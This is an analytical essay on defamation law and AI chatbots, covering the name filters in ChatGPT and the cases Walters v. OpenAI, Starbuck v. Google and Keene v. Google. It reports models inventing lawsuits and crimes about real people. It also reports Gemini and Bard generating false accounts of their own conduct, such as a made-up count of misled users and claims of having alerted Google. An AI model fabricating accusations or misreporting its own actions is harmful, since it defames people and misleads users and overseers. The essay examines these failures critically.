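- Hood is an Australian mayor. ChatGPT claimed that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. Fortune (2023) reported that Hood had worked there but, according to his lawyers, was the person who reported the bribes, and that nobody had charged him. He later settled with OpenAI out of court.
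- Turley is an American law professor. ChatGPT accused him of involvement in a sexual harassment scandal that never happened and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told reporters that he had never threatened to sue and that OpenAI had never contacted him, according to TechSpot.
- Scorza is an Italian lawyer who had posted advice on using the right to be forgotten to make OpenAI delete personal data, as Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* notes. He was also one of the four board members at the meeting that adopted Decision 755.

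OpenAI explained only the Mayer case. It told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and that it was working on a fix. In a statement quoted by Mind Matters, it also said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It would not say whether the Mayer block was related to a request to be forgotten.

Explanations for the other blocks are partly guesswork. Benj Edwards, writing for the news site Ars Technica, traced the filter to April 2023 and the settlement with Hood. Techdirt objected that nobody outside OpenAI knows why each name was on the list. The case for a link is strong for Hood, plausible for Turley and Scorza, and absent for Zittrain and Faber.

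The accusations against Hood and Turley also look like different kinds of error. Hood really was part of the bribery story, so the model had probably learned the connection but given him the wrong role. The article about Turley did not exist, so the model must have made it up. A filter on names treats both errors the same way, which is useful to OpenAI because the company cannot tell them apart.

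### What the filter cost

A filter that matches names cannot distinguish people who share one. Edwards estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people are called David Mayer. His article, reposted as Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil with that name. Someone could also stop ChatGPT from reading a web page by putting a blocked name on it.

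The filter also hid accurate information. After OpenAI fixed the Mayer problem, Entrepreneur found that the other five names still produced an error, even for a question as simple as who Jonathan Turley is. Users could not learn about Turley's academic work from ChatGPT, or find out that Brian Hood had reported the bribes, the fact that best rebuts the accusation against him.

A visible error message also reveals that the person is on a list. Within days, journalists had collected the names and were speculating about who had complained. If the chatbot broke down at the name of a private person such as Anna Berg, the baker, a customer might become suspicious. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having the chatbot reply as it does when asked about people it has no information about.

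Even with these drawbacks, the protection was incomplete. The block did not apply to the API, so the same false statement could still appear in another company's product. A filter that checks only for a name would also miss an accusation against "the owner of the bakery on Mill Street" if the answer did not include her name.

### Which view each remedy assumes

OpenAI does not have to choose between the storage, generation and opinion views to run these procedures, but each remedy makes more sense under one of them:

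| Remedy | What changes | The view behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training to correct a statement | The weights | Mainly the storage view, because new training replaces something the model has learned. Teaching the model to decline also fits the generation view. |
| Blocking the statement in answers | The software around the model | The generation view, because blocking is a complete remedy only if the weights hold nothing about the person. |
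| Leaving the data out of later training | The next model | The storage view, because the aim is to stop training from leaving the data in new weights. |
| Warning that answers may be wrong | What the reader knows | The opinion view, because the reader has to check the statement. |

It is therefore a little surprising that OpenAI, which says its model stores nothing about people, first tries to change the weights and uses a filter only when that fails. It probably does this because further training can leave the rest of a person's information available, while a crude filter blocks all of it.

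A filter could avoid much of the damage by blocking a claim instead of a name. Software could check whether an answer links Hood to a conviction and stop only that statement, so ChatGPT could still describe his part in exposing the bribery. This is harder than matching a name, because the model can word the same accusation in many ways. OpenAI would also have to keep a record of each false accusation to recognise it. For an invented conviction, such a filter would help the person nearly as much as a correction could, if OpenAI applied it to every product that uses the model.

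## Walters v. OpenAI and the defence that no reader would believe it

Brian Hood settled with OpenAI and Jonathan Turley never sued, so neither dispute produced a ruling on whether a chatbot's invention can be defamatory. The radio host Mark Walters got a ruling, but he lost. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, finding no dispute of fact that needed a trial. The case was the first of its kind against an AI developer, as the legal scholar Clay Calvert notes in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025).

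### What ChatGPT wrote about Walters

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a US gun-rights group, sued Robert Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com and sat on SAF's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. He pasted parts of the text into ChatGPT and got an accurate one. He then opened a new chat and pasted only a link to the document. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out what followed:

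1. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.
2. Riehl pasted the link again. ChatGPT now produced a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer.
3. Riehl asked whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes and named the treasurer as Mark Walters.
4. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT supplied one.
5. Riehl later asked for news reports about the case. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021.

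Walters hosts two national radio shows and calls himself "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". He had never been SAF's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT also generated the full text of a complaint against him by SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, with a case number that belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. Riehl phoned Gottlieb, who told him it was all made up. Riehl knew the accusation was false about 90 minutes after it appeared, and he never published it.

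In the two chats, the model summarised the complaint correctly when it was given the text, but invented a different lawsuit when it was given only a web address. Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts again the next day and could not reproduce the accusation. That fits the generation view, so the case tested how defamation law treats a statement the model had probably never stored.

### Why the judge did not treat the accusation as a statement of fact

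In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The judge held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have done so. One reason was that OpenAI had warned him repeatedly:

- The terms of use, which he had accepted, cautioned that output might "not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and told users to check it.
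- A line under the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."
- A notice at log-in, which OpenAI quoted in an earlier motion, stated that the system "may occasionally generate misleading or incorrect information".
- The chat itself contained the replies about internet access and the 2021 cutoff.

The judge also considered that Riehl had the real complaint and a press release about it, and that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional responses" before. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the judge's conclusion that such a user would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". The judge added that Riehl had not in fact believed it.

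The evidence on that last point was less clear than the ruling suggests. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted Riehl's testimony that the statements were "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". OpenAI quoted passages in which Riehl said he knew at once that something was wrong. Both accounts can be true, because Riehl knew that the summary did not match the complaint he had asked about but wondered for a while whether ChatGPT had found a second, real lawsuit. Shortly after Walters sued, Riehl told PopSci that the level of detail had made him question what he thought he knew about the people involved. A court deciding whether to hold a trial must read the evidence in favour of the party who wants one, so Riehl's uncertainty was probably Walters's best argument.

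The warnings in the chat were also weaker than a list of them suggests. ChatGPT first generated a denial that it could open the link and then a reply that it could, and Riehl testified that he stopped believing the denial. The message about September 2021 came only after the accusation. When Riehl later challenged the answer, ChatGPT generated a reply that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

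### No fault, and an expert nobody answered

The judge's second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. In Georgia, even a private person suing for defamation must prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable member of its profession would have taken. Plaintiffs normally use an expert witness to prove what that standard of care is, and Walters had none.

In a report for OpenAI, Christopher White wrote that every major language model can hallucinate and that it is "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every way in which one might do so. A company cannot check each answer first, he wrote, because the model writes almost instantly. He also wrote that OpenAI had "gone to great lengths" to reduce errors, for instance by refining its models with human feedback. Walters offered nothing to contradict White, so the judge could treat OpenAI's care as undisputed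 and decide the question without a jury.

Walters argued that releasing a program known to invent facts was itself negligent. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. That is a good answer to the argument Walters made, but he could have made a narrower one. ChatGPT could not open Riehl's link, so a safeguard against summarising unopened documents might have prevented this particular accusation. White's evidence that nobody can prevent every error does not address whether OpenAI could reasonably have prevented this one. An opposing expert could have used Kalai and colleagues' argument that the industry's own tests reward guessing, but they published it four months after the ruling.

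The judge also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters objected that there had been no public controversy about embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT invented one. He also argued that a company that constantly warns users its answers may be false knows it is circulating falsehoods, like a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". He added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did.

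The judge required evidence that somebody at OpenAI had reason to know that this output was probably false, and there was none. That requirement is sound, because knowing that some answers are wrong is different from doubting a particular one. The warnings therefore helped OpenAI in two ways, by giving Riehl a reason to disbelieve the accusation and by serving as evidence of the company's good faith.

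### No damages

The third ground was that Walters could not recover any money. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains how each kind of damages failed:

| Kind of damages | Why Walters could not recover them |
|---|---|
| Actual, for proven harm | He admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him. |
| Presumed, because the statement accused him of a crime | His admission rebutted the presumption. |
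| Punitive | He had not asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law requires, and had not proved actual malice. |

Walters argued that asking for a retraction would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not take back a sentence from a finished chat. But a request would have let OpenAI know which statement to prevent in future. Walters also complained that OpenAI would not say whether it had done anything to stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation. That complaint would have been stronger if he had asked before suing.

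Each ground was enough to decide the case, so OpenAI would have won even if the judge had rejected its argument about warnings. A Georgia trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, declined to apply it to a Delaware case in which the parties had not yet gathered evidence.

### How close this comes to the opinion view

The judge discounted the accusation because of what OpenAI had told Riehl and what Riehl already knew, not because it was an opinion. Under Milkovich it is a claim of fact, since anyone can check court records to find out whether Gottlieb sued Walters. The practical result is the same as if the claim were an opinion. But "Walters is a poor broadcaster" is an opinion whoever reads it, and the judge's reasoning depends on the reader, so the embezzlement claim might still defame Walters if ChatGPT generated it for someone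 who knew nothing about SAF.

Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes OpenAI's broader suggestion that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be factual. On that argument, treating a model's statements as generated would mean treating them all as opinion, since every sentence a model writes comes from probabilities. But readers respond to what a sentence states, not to how software chose the words. The model's correct answer about Donald Trump's birthday is just as probabilistic, and users reasonably take it as fact.

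In an earlier article for AEI, Calvert read OpenAI's defence as a claim that users should treat its output as fiction. He compared it to the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision to protect a crude magazine parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. The comparison is weak because a parody's exaggeration shows that it is a joke, whereas names and a case number make an invented lawsuit look real. Walters also cited *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), in which a Georgia court held that labelling a book a novel does not prevent liability if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing real events.

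OpenAI relied on cases in which claims had failed because of cautious language. Walters replied that those cases involved opinions, predictions or general advice, while OpenAI had presented the accusations as fact and added only a generic notice. The placement of a warning matters. Had ChatGPT written, "I cannot open this link, so what follows is a guess", the warning would have applied specifically to the accusation, whereas the notice under the text box applied equally to the accurate summary Riehl had received earlier.

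### What the scholars would put in its place

Eugene Volokh, a law professor then at UCLA, had already rejected the defence based on general warnings. According to CJR, he tested ChatGPT in March 2023 and found that it falsely said a public figure had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and invented a Reuters quotation as support. In *Large Libel Models* (2023), he worked out how existing law would apply to such statements.

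Volokh argues that a warning cannot work as a contractual waiver, because Riehl could accept the risk of being misled but could not give up Walters's right to sue. He also holds that words can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error, so a warning does not make a statement harmless. Defamation law has long allowed claims against people who repeat a rumour and call it a rumour.

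For public figures, Volokh places most weight on what the company does after someone reports a false statement. Its staff probably don't know about the statement until then, but once they do, they can block it. If they choose not to, a court could find that they knowingly or recklessly let the program repeat it. For private people who can prove a loss, Volokh would also allow claims that the company designed its program negligently, for example by not having it check quotations. He accepts the drawback that juries would have to decide which designs are technically feasible, as they already do for cars and medicines.

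Walters would have lost under this approach too, because OpenAI first learned of the accusation from his lawsuit and he had suffered no loss. Volokh therefore disagrees only with the first ground of the ruling.

Other writers would borrow from product liability, the law on defective goods, to judge fault, as Nina Brown proposed in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023). Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) developed the idea in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, filed in Walters for a New York University law clinic that supported neither side. They argued that reasonable users could believe ChatGPT despite the warnings, partly because OpenAI marketed it as reliable. But they also wanted plaintiffs to identify specific conduct that created an unreasonable risk. Courts would judge design choices before release under product liability, and supervision afterwards under agency law, which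 governs responsibility for those who act on one's behalf.

This would have changed the question about OpenAI's care. Under the negligence standard the judge applied, OpenAI's position as an industry leader helped its defence. Under a design test, a plaintiff could argue that the whole industry had neglected an affordable safeguard. Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but he worried that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. Product liability would still involve expensive disputes between experts, however, and it normally covers physical injury and property damage, so courts would be applying its test of fault to a different kind of harm.

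Actual malice is harder to adapt because it concerns what a person knew. A writer for the Dallas Bar Association (2026) asked how a doctrine about a human's state of mind can apply to a language model. OpenAI suggested in a footnote to its memorandum that Walters was highly unlikely ever to prove actual malice about a computer's output. Walters called this untenable because a company could then escape liability by removing people from the process. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) also found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model generates, but opposed blanket immunity.

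Volokh's focus on complaints solves part of this problem, because a court can examine the state of mind of a person who reads a complaint. It does not help with the first false answer, which may be the one that causes someone to lose a job.

Calvert defends the ruling as good policy because he thinks it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what chatbots tell them. Goldman noted that if the disclaimers do suffice, "this litigation genre is moot". A company that warns its users would then gain no further protection from defamation suits by making its answers more accurate. Only the ruling's second ground, on fault, rewards that effort.

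### A reader who cannot check

Suppose that a flour supplier asks a chatbot whether he should let Anna Berg, the baker, pay a month late. The chatbot answers that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. The facts that counted against Walters look different here:

| What the judge relied on | Riehl | The flour supplier |
|---|---|---|
| General warnings | He had seen them repeatedly. | He has seen the same ones. |
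| Signs of trouble in the chat | ChatGPT had denied that it could open the link. | There are none, only a confident answer. |
| A document to compare | He had the real complaint. | He has nothing. |
| Personal knowledge | He knew Walters and SAF well. | He has never met her. |
| Someone to ask | He phoned the supposed accuser. | He can ask her, but would expect a guilty person to deny it. |

A reader without Riehl's reasons to doubt the answer has only the general warnings. A web search that finds nothing would not show him that the answer is false, because newspapers do not report every conviction. If a court held that the warnings alone would stop a reasonable person in his position from taking the answer as fact, almost no chatbot statement could be defamatory. The Walters ruling does not require that result, because the judge also relied on Riehl's circumstances.

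The supplier also does not need to believe the accusation to act on it. Suppose the flour cost him €950 and he would sell it to her for €1,000. If p is the probability that she will not pay, then giving credit is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 50 > p × 950

which means that p must be below 5%. If the warning lowers his belief in the conviction from 90% to 20%, and he expects a convicted fraudster not to pay, he will still refuse. This supports Volokh's argument that a statement can do damage even when its readers know it may be wrong. The judge's second reason on meaning, that Riehl did not believe the accusation, would also cause difficulty here, because the supplier neither believes the answer nor dismisses it.

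The other two grounds would be easier for Anna Berg to overcome than they were for Walters. As a private person, she would need to prove only negligence to recover her actual losses, and the refused credit may have cost her money. She would still need an expert to show which precaution the company should have taken. She would also have to find out why the supplier refused, and he has no reason to tell her that he asked a chatbot.

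## Starbuck v. Google and Keene v. Google after the company was told

Mark Walters sued OpenAI without first asking it to correct ChatGPT's accusation, but Robby Starbuck and Jimmy Keene say they warned Google about false statements and that its software kept generating more. Their cases are among the libel claims over AI output now in US courts, of which Volokh has counted at least nine. In 2026 the judges let both cases go ahead, except for the claim over one statement about Keene. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so neither ruling establishes what Google did.

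### Starbuck's warnings and the 22 statements

Starbuck is a filmmaker and conservative activist in Tennessee who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. He had already sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) recounts. Meta settled that August, and he became its adviser on AI bias.

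His dispute with Google began with Bard, the company's first public chatbot. In his complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he alleges that in December 2023 Bard described him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles and books that did not exist. It also produced arguments for executing him. He describes three rounds of warnings:

- On 13 December 2023 he posted about the problem on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day and asked for details by email.
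- On 22 February 2024 he posted again, and a senior director working on Bard began to follow his account. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help him and had resigned.
- On 31 July and 12 August 2025 his lawyers wrote to Google, and its legal support team confirmed that it had received the letters.

All 22 statements he is suing over came later, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Most of the August statements came from Google's open-weight model Gemma, and most of the later ones from Gemini, which had replaced Bard. They included accusations that he had raped a minor, a conviction for assault in 2001, and a shooting over a parking space in Nashville. Google did not argue that any of them was true.

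The details kept changing. His accuser was "Brittany McPhail" on 21 August and "Heather Montgomery" five days later. The model seems to have invented new details each time, although the claim about 6 January appears four times in the list. If it had stored a single false report about him, it would probably have repeated the same names.

### Why Google's three arguments failed

Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion in full on 24 July 2026. In Delaware a claim survives if success is possible, which is a lower standard than the plausibility federal courts require. At trial Starbuck would need to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, so the ruling is a weak indication of who will win.

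Google argued first that Tennessee law applied, because Starbuck lives there, and that Tennessee does not presume damages. Adams replied that Tennessee courts accept emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck had said he feared that someone who believed the accusations would attack his family, while the FBI was already investigating death threats against him. His claim therefore survived under either state's law, so she did not have to choose between them.

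Google's second argument was that Starbuck had not shown publication, meaning that someone else had received the statements. Starbuck had mentioned his children, his colleagues and two strangers. One stranger was a woman whose mothers' group had looked him up while deciding whether to support his business causes, and the other believed he had joined the riot at the Capitol. Adams held that he did not yet have to name them. She reasoned that if plaintiffs had to identify individual readers at the outset, hardly anyone could sue over a false statement that reached thousands or millions of people.

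This causes him a problem later, because he dated the two conversations only to 2025 and both strangers may have read their answers before his lawyers wrote to Google. Neither conversation is tied to any of the 22 statements. His lawyer accepted at the hearing that Google would eventually want the strangers' names and testimony.

Google's third argument was that nothing showed actual malice. Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for the motion, so he had to allege that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. When the defendant is a company, a plaintiff must "bring home" that state of mind to the people responsible for the publication. Google objected that Starbuck had not disclosed what the two letters said, and that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers.

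Adams answered that the letters might have identified the same accusations, and that the people who police the chatbot's answers might have read the letters and failed to act when they could have. She also would not assume that Google's lawyers had no part in policing the output, since running such a system is "certainly a team effort". The earlier warnings about Bard also mattered, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini. Claims Journal reported that Google might be liable for what Bard generated, but Starbuck uses Bard's statements only as evidence of what the company knew.

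Google relied on the Walters ruling in its arguments on both publication and malice. Adams distinguished that ruling because the Georgia judge had made it after the parties gathered evidence, including an expert report that Walters left unanswered. She added that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement. She also declined to consider Google's warnings about accuracy, because nothing before her showed their contents or which users saw them.

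The opinion leaves open the largest question, whether an AI output "can be defamatory". Adams noted in a footnote that Google had assumed it could be, but only for this motion. She took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable in the "murky waters" of defamation law. Google can still argue later that a generated sentence is not the kind of statement anyone is liable for.

### What a chatbot can report about itself

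Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from Gemini itself. He alleges that on 9 September 2025 it generated an answer attributing its false statements to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. It also generated text saying that it had delivered falsehoods about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" and that its attempts to alert Google had "been met with inaction".

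Google pointed out that Starbuck wanted the court to believe a chatbot he accused of constant fabrication. Adams thought this amounted to asking her to infer that the chatbot never told the truth, which she could not do at this stage. She wrote that the software might count the users it misinforms and might be able to "review and understand its own programming". She inferred from the figure of 2.8 million that at least some of the 22 statements had reached other people, and she treated the supposed confession as support for actual malice.

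Google did not need such a sweeping inference. Even if a model is right about many things, its weights cannot contain a count of what it later told people, because developers fix the weights before the public uses the model. The number could have been genuine only if software had looked it up in Google's records and placed it in the model's input, and the complaint mentions no such lookup. Otherwise, Gemini generated the figure as it would generate a birthday it had no information about. The seven exact digits after the word "approximately" also suggest that nobody counted.

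The complaint contains better evidence against these self-reports than anything Google cited. When Starbuck asked Bard in 2023 whether it had ever lied about him, it generated a confession that also said Google had "acknowledged the error and apologized to Starbuck". By his own account, Google had done neither. In August 2025 Gemma produced a retraction of the sexual abuse claims and, in the same answer, attributed new complaints of workplace mistreatment to the women it had invented. Starbuck also gives the 2.8 million figure in one place as the total on the day he sued, 22 October, but elsewhere he appears to date the answer containing it to 9 September. A real count would probably have risen in those six weeks.

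The claim of bias is a little more credible, because a bias could be in the weights. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to prefer risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, without being trained to describe themselves. A model's account of its own tendencies can therefore carry some information. But Gemini's answer also named a cause, the wishes of Google's executives, which no model could observe in itself. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude said it had added two numbers by the method taught in schools, when its internal calculation had worked differently. And if the conversation already contained false accusations and angry questions, a confession was a natural way to continue it. The complaint reproduces few of the questions, and Google says that Starbuck manipulated the answers.

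Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker", which implies that the chatbot had information to reveal. US rules of evidence, however, can require a party who relies on a computer's output to show that the process behind it produces accurate results. Starbuck would be offering Gemini's account of Google alongside 22 examples of the same process producing false statements.

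Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, gives both parties better ways to check:

| What Gemini generated | Where a real record would be | What discovery could show |
|---|---|---|
| 2,843,917 users received falsehoods about Starbuck | Google's saved chats, if it kept them | How many people asked about him and how many answers contained an accusation |
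| Google's executives had the bias built in | Emails, training instructions and the examples used in fine-tuning | Whether anybody gave such an instruction |
| The chatbot alerted Google, which did nothing | Staff messages and error reports | Whether the software can send such alerts, and what staff did after Starbuck's own warnings |

Experts could also test for bias. Starbuck offers one comparison, Bard's refusal to argue for the execution of the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This is weak evidence because it is a single refusal, and the question may have been worded differently. A useful test would ask the same questions about many conservatives and many equally well-known liberals, and count the crimes invented about each group. Experts should also ask Gemini, in new chats, how many people it has misled about a made-up person. If it gives another seven-digit number, its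 earlier number is worthless as evidence.

### A life sentence credited to Wikipedia

Keene's case concerns AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked as an FBI informant in prison and helped gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. The authorities later expunged Keene's conviction, and his memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

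Keene alleges that between 24 May and 27 June 2025, searches for his net worth and for whether he was still alive produced Overviews that described him as serving life without parole. One added that he had murdered three women, and another placed him in Butner, North Carolina. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), which quotes the ruling at length, records that each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that contained none of these claims. Relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the Overviews.

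The man serving a life sentence at Butner is Hall. The software probably attached his punishment to Keene while summarising text about both. If so, the answer was a misreport of retrieved text, not something recalled from the weights or invented from nothing. Keene has no claim against Wikipedia, because its page did not contain the error.

Google's defence was a version of the opinion view. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued in its reply brief of 12 January 2026 that ordinary users would not take Overviews as fact because of their disclaimers. Google also argued that an Overview is only a starting point, and that anyone could have followed the link and found the mistake.

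Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago rejected these arguments on 14 September 2026. He did not consider the disclaimer that Overviews "may include mistakes". Keene's complaint did not mention it, and his lawyers said it had not appeared in their test searches. Whether it appeared is a factual question for later in the case, so the judge did not decide how much a visible disclaimer would help Google's defense.

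Durkin decided that linking to a correct source does not cure a false summary. He thought the link made matters worse, because a citation suggests that the summary reports checkable facts and that readers need not look further. A user would discover the contradiction only by opening the Wikipedia page, and an ordinary user has no reason to do that. This applies the reasoning in *Milkovich* to a new format, because citing Wikipedia implies a factual basis much as a columnist's "in my opinion" can.

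He found Walters "wholly distinct" because Riehl had deliberately used a chatbot and had many reasons to doubt its answer. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants information and has not asked for AI work product. This distinction is convincing for Riehl but less so for chatbot users in general. Arve Hjalmar Holmen typed a plain factual question into ChatGPT, and he could say he was seeking information as much as any Google user. The cases differ in the reader's purpose and knowledge rather than in the type of product.

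Keene may not sue over the Overview that said he "was convicted of drug trafficking", which was the closest of the four to the truth, but his case goes forward on the other three. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists four new statements from the amended complaint he filed on 14 October 2026. On 15 June 2026, an Overview allegedly said he was serving a life sentence in Butner. Others allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and one said he had received a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies that he ever sold guns or faced a weapons charge. Google had not answered the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it. A court may find it harder to treat "kingpin" as a provable fact than a life sentence.

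### Whether the output is speech, and whose

Both judges applied defamation law, which presupposes a statement and somebody responsible for it. The question of whether a chatbot's output is speech at all arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. The company argued that the constitutional protection of speech barred her claims. On 21 May 2025, two days after the Walters ruling, Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because she thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties agreed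 in January 2026 to settle, so no appeal court reviewed the point.

Garcia was not a defamation case, but its reasoning could help either side in one. The actual malice rule exists to protect speech, so if generated text is not speech, a company could lose that protection and Starbuck might have to prove much less. But a company could also argue that if the text is nobody's speech, it is nobody's statement and cannot defame. Plaintiffs would then have to rely on product liability. Conway allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design, but such claims are poorly suited to lost reputation. Google took neither position in Starbuck's case. It assumed that the output could be defamatory and claimed the protection that public debate receives.

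Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 addresses the second point, who is responsible. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied, so people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. However, the definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, and Google did not raise it among its three arguments against Starbuck.

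Under the GDPR, a company benefits from the view that a model generates its statements, because it then has nothing in the weights to erase. In an American libel case, Section 230 gives the same company a reason to argue for storage, since it could say that a website made the accusation and the model only passed it on. That argument fails for Starbuck's invented accusers, whom no website had mentioned, and for Keene, because the linked page did not contain the claim. It would be much stronger if an Overview quoted a defamatory blog post word for word. A paraphrase that added nothing would be a difficult case.

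The classification also determines whether a warning to the company matters. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even after a man had repeatedly told it that an anonymous user was posting offensive advertisements with his telephone number. Starbuck's and Keene's complaints matter because Google's own software wrote the statements. If a chatbot's answers counted as somebody else's content, the complaints would not affect Google's liability.

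### What notice changes

For a private person such as Anna Berg, who has to prove only negligence, notice changes what a reasonable company would do. American courts sometimes express this with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose it costs $200 to test a chatbot's answers about one person and block a false accusation, and that such an accusation would cost the person $50,000. Before anybody complains, the chance that the chatbot will falsely accuse this particular baker might be one in 100,000. The expected loss is then 50 cents, and nobody would expect the company to spend $200 to prevent it. If she sends the company a false accusation that the chatbot makes repeatedly, the chance of another might be 40%, and the expected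 loss is $20,000. These numbers are invented, but a report like hers does raise the probability that the company should assign to another accusation.

Starbuck must show more than an unreasonable omission, and Bot Mutiny reports that the Chicago court treated Keene, too, as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. American courts ask whether the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth. A complaint does not automatically create such doubts, because guilty people also deny accusations and a newspaper may still trust its reporter. A chatbot company has no reporter to trust, and when the answer cites articles, its staff can check within minutes whether they exist. If they don't, the company has no remaining reason to think the accusation is true.

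Keene's evidence that Google knew its statements were false looks better than Starbuck's. He says he complained on 27 May and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI. If he can prove that, he need not argue about whether anyone believed him. The Overview that placed him in Butner on 27 June came after two of those complaints, and allegedly returned almost a year after the third. Google could still answer that its staff tried to fix the problem and failed, which would be carelessness at most. Emails and records of what they changed should show whether they tried.

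It is unclear which statements Starbuck's letters gave Google notice of. If a database had held a false conviction, one letter would have identified the entry, and any later appearance would have been the same statement. But Gemini and Gemma produced different accusations from week to week, and his lawyers could hardly have warned Google in August about a shooting that the software first described in October. If a warning covers only the exact accusation, a company can ignore it and wait for the model to generate a different one. If it covers everything false that the model may later generate about the person, one letter makes the company responsible for statements nobody has yet seen.

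A workable middle course is to ask what the company learned from the warning. One wrong date of birth is little evidence about the next answer. But if the software repeatedly invents crimes for a man and cites fake articles to support them, it is unsafe on the subject of that man, and a company that knows this and keeps letting it answer questions about his criminal record takes a known risk. Under this approach, Google is not excused because the statements are generated, since it still knew of the software's tendency to make them, even if it did not know of a stored entry. The approach covers only products the company controls. Google can filter Gemini or withdraw a Gemma service, but it cannot correct copies of Gemma's weights that other people have downloaded.

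The missing letters also show how much a complaint's wording can matter. Adams could suppose that they listed the right accusations because she had to read the gaps in Starbuck's favour, but a jury will not have to. Anna Berg should send the exact question and answer, the date and the name of the product, explain how the company can check that the accusation is false, and ask it to pass the letter to the people who control the chatbot's answers. She should then ask the chatbot the same question at intervals and keep the results, because an identical accusation after the company has replied would be much better evidence than anything the chatbot might generate about its own motives.

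## German rulings on whether AI search summaries are Google's own statements

In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht, or LG) treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements after they blamed two publishers for the practices of unrelated firms. Four days later, a regional court in Berlin took a very different view of Overviews in a dispute about perfume. The Munich ruling came before a similar case in the United States, where a Chicago judge in September 2026 let Jimmy Keene sue over an Overview that wrongly attributed another man's life sentence to him.

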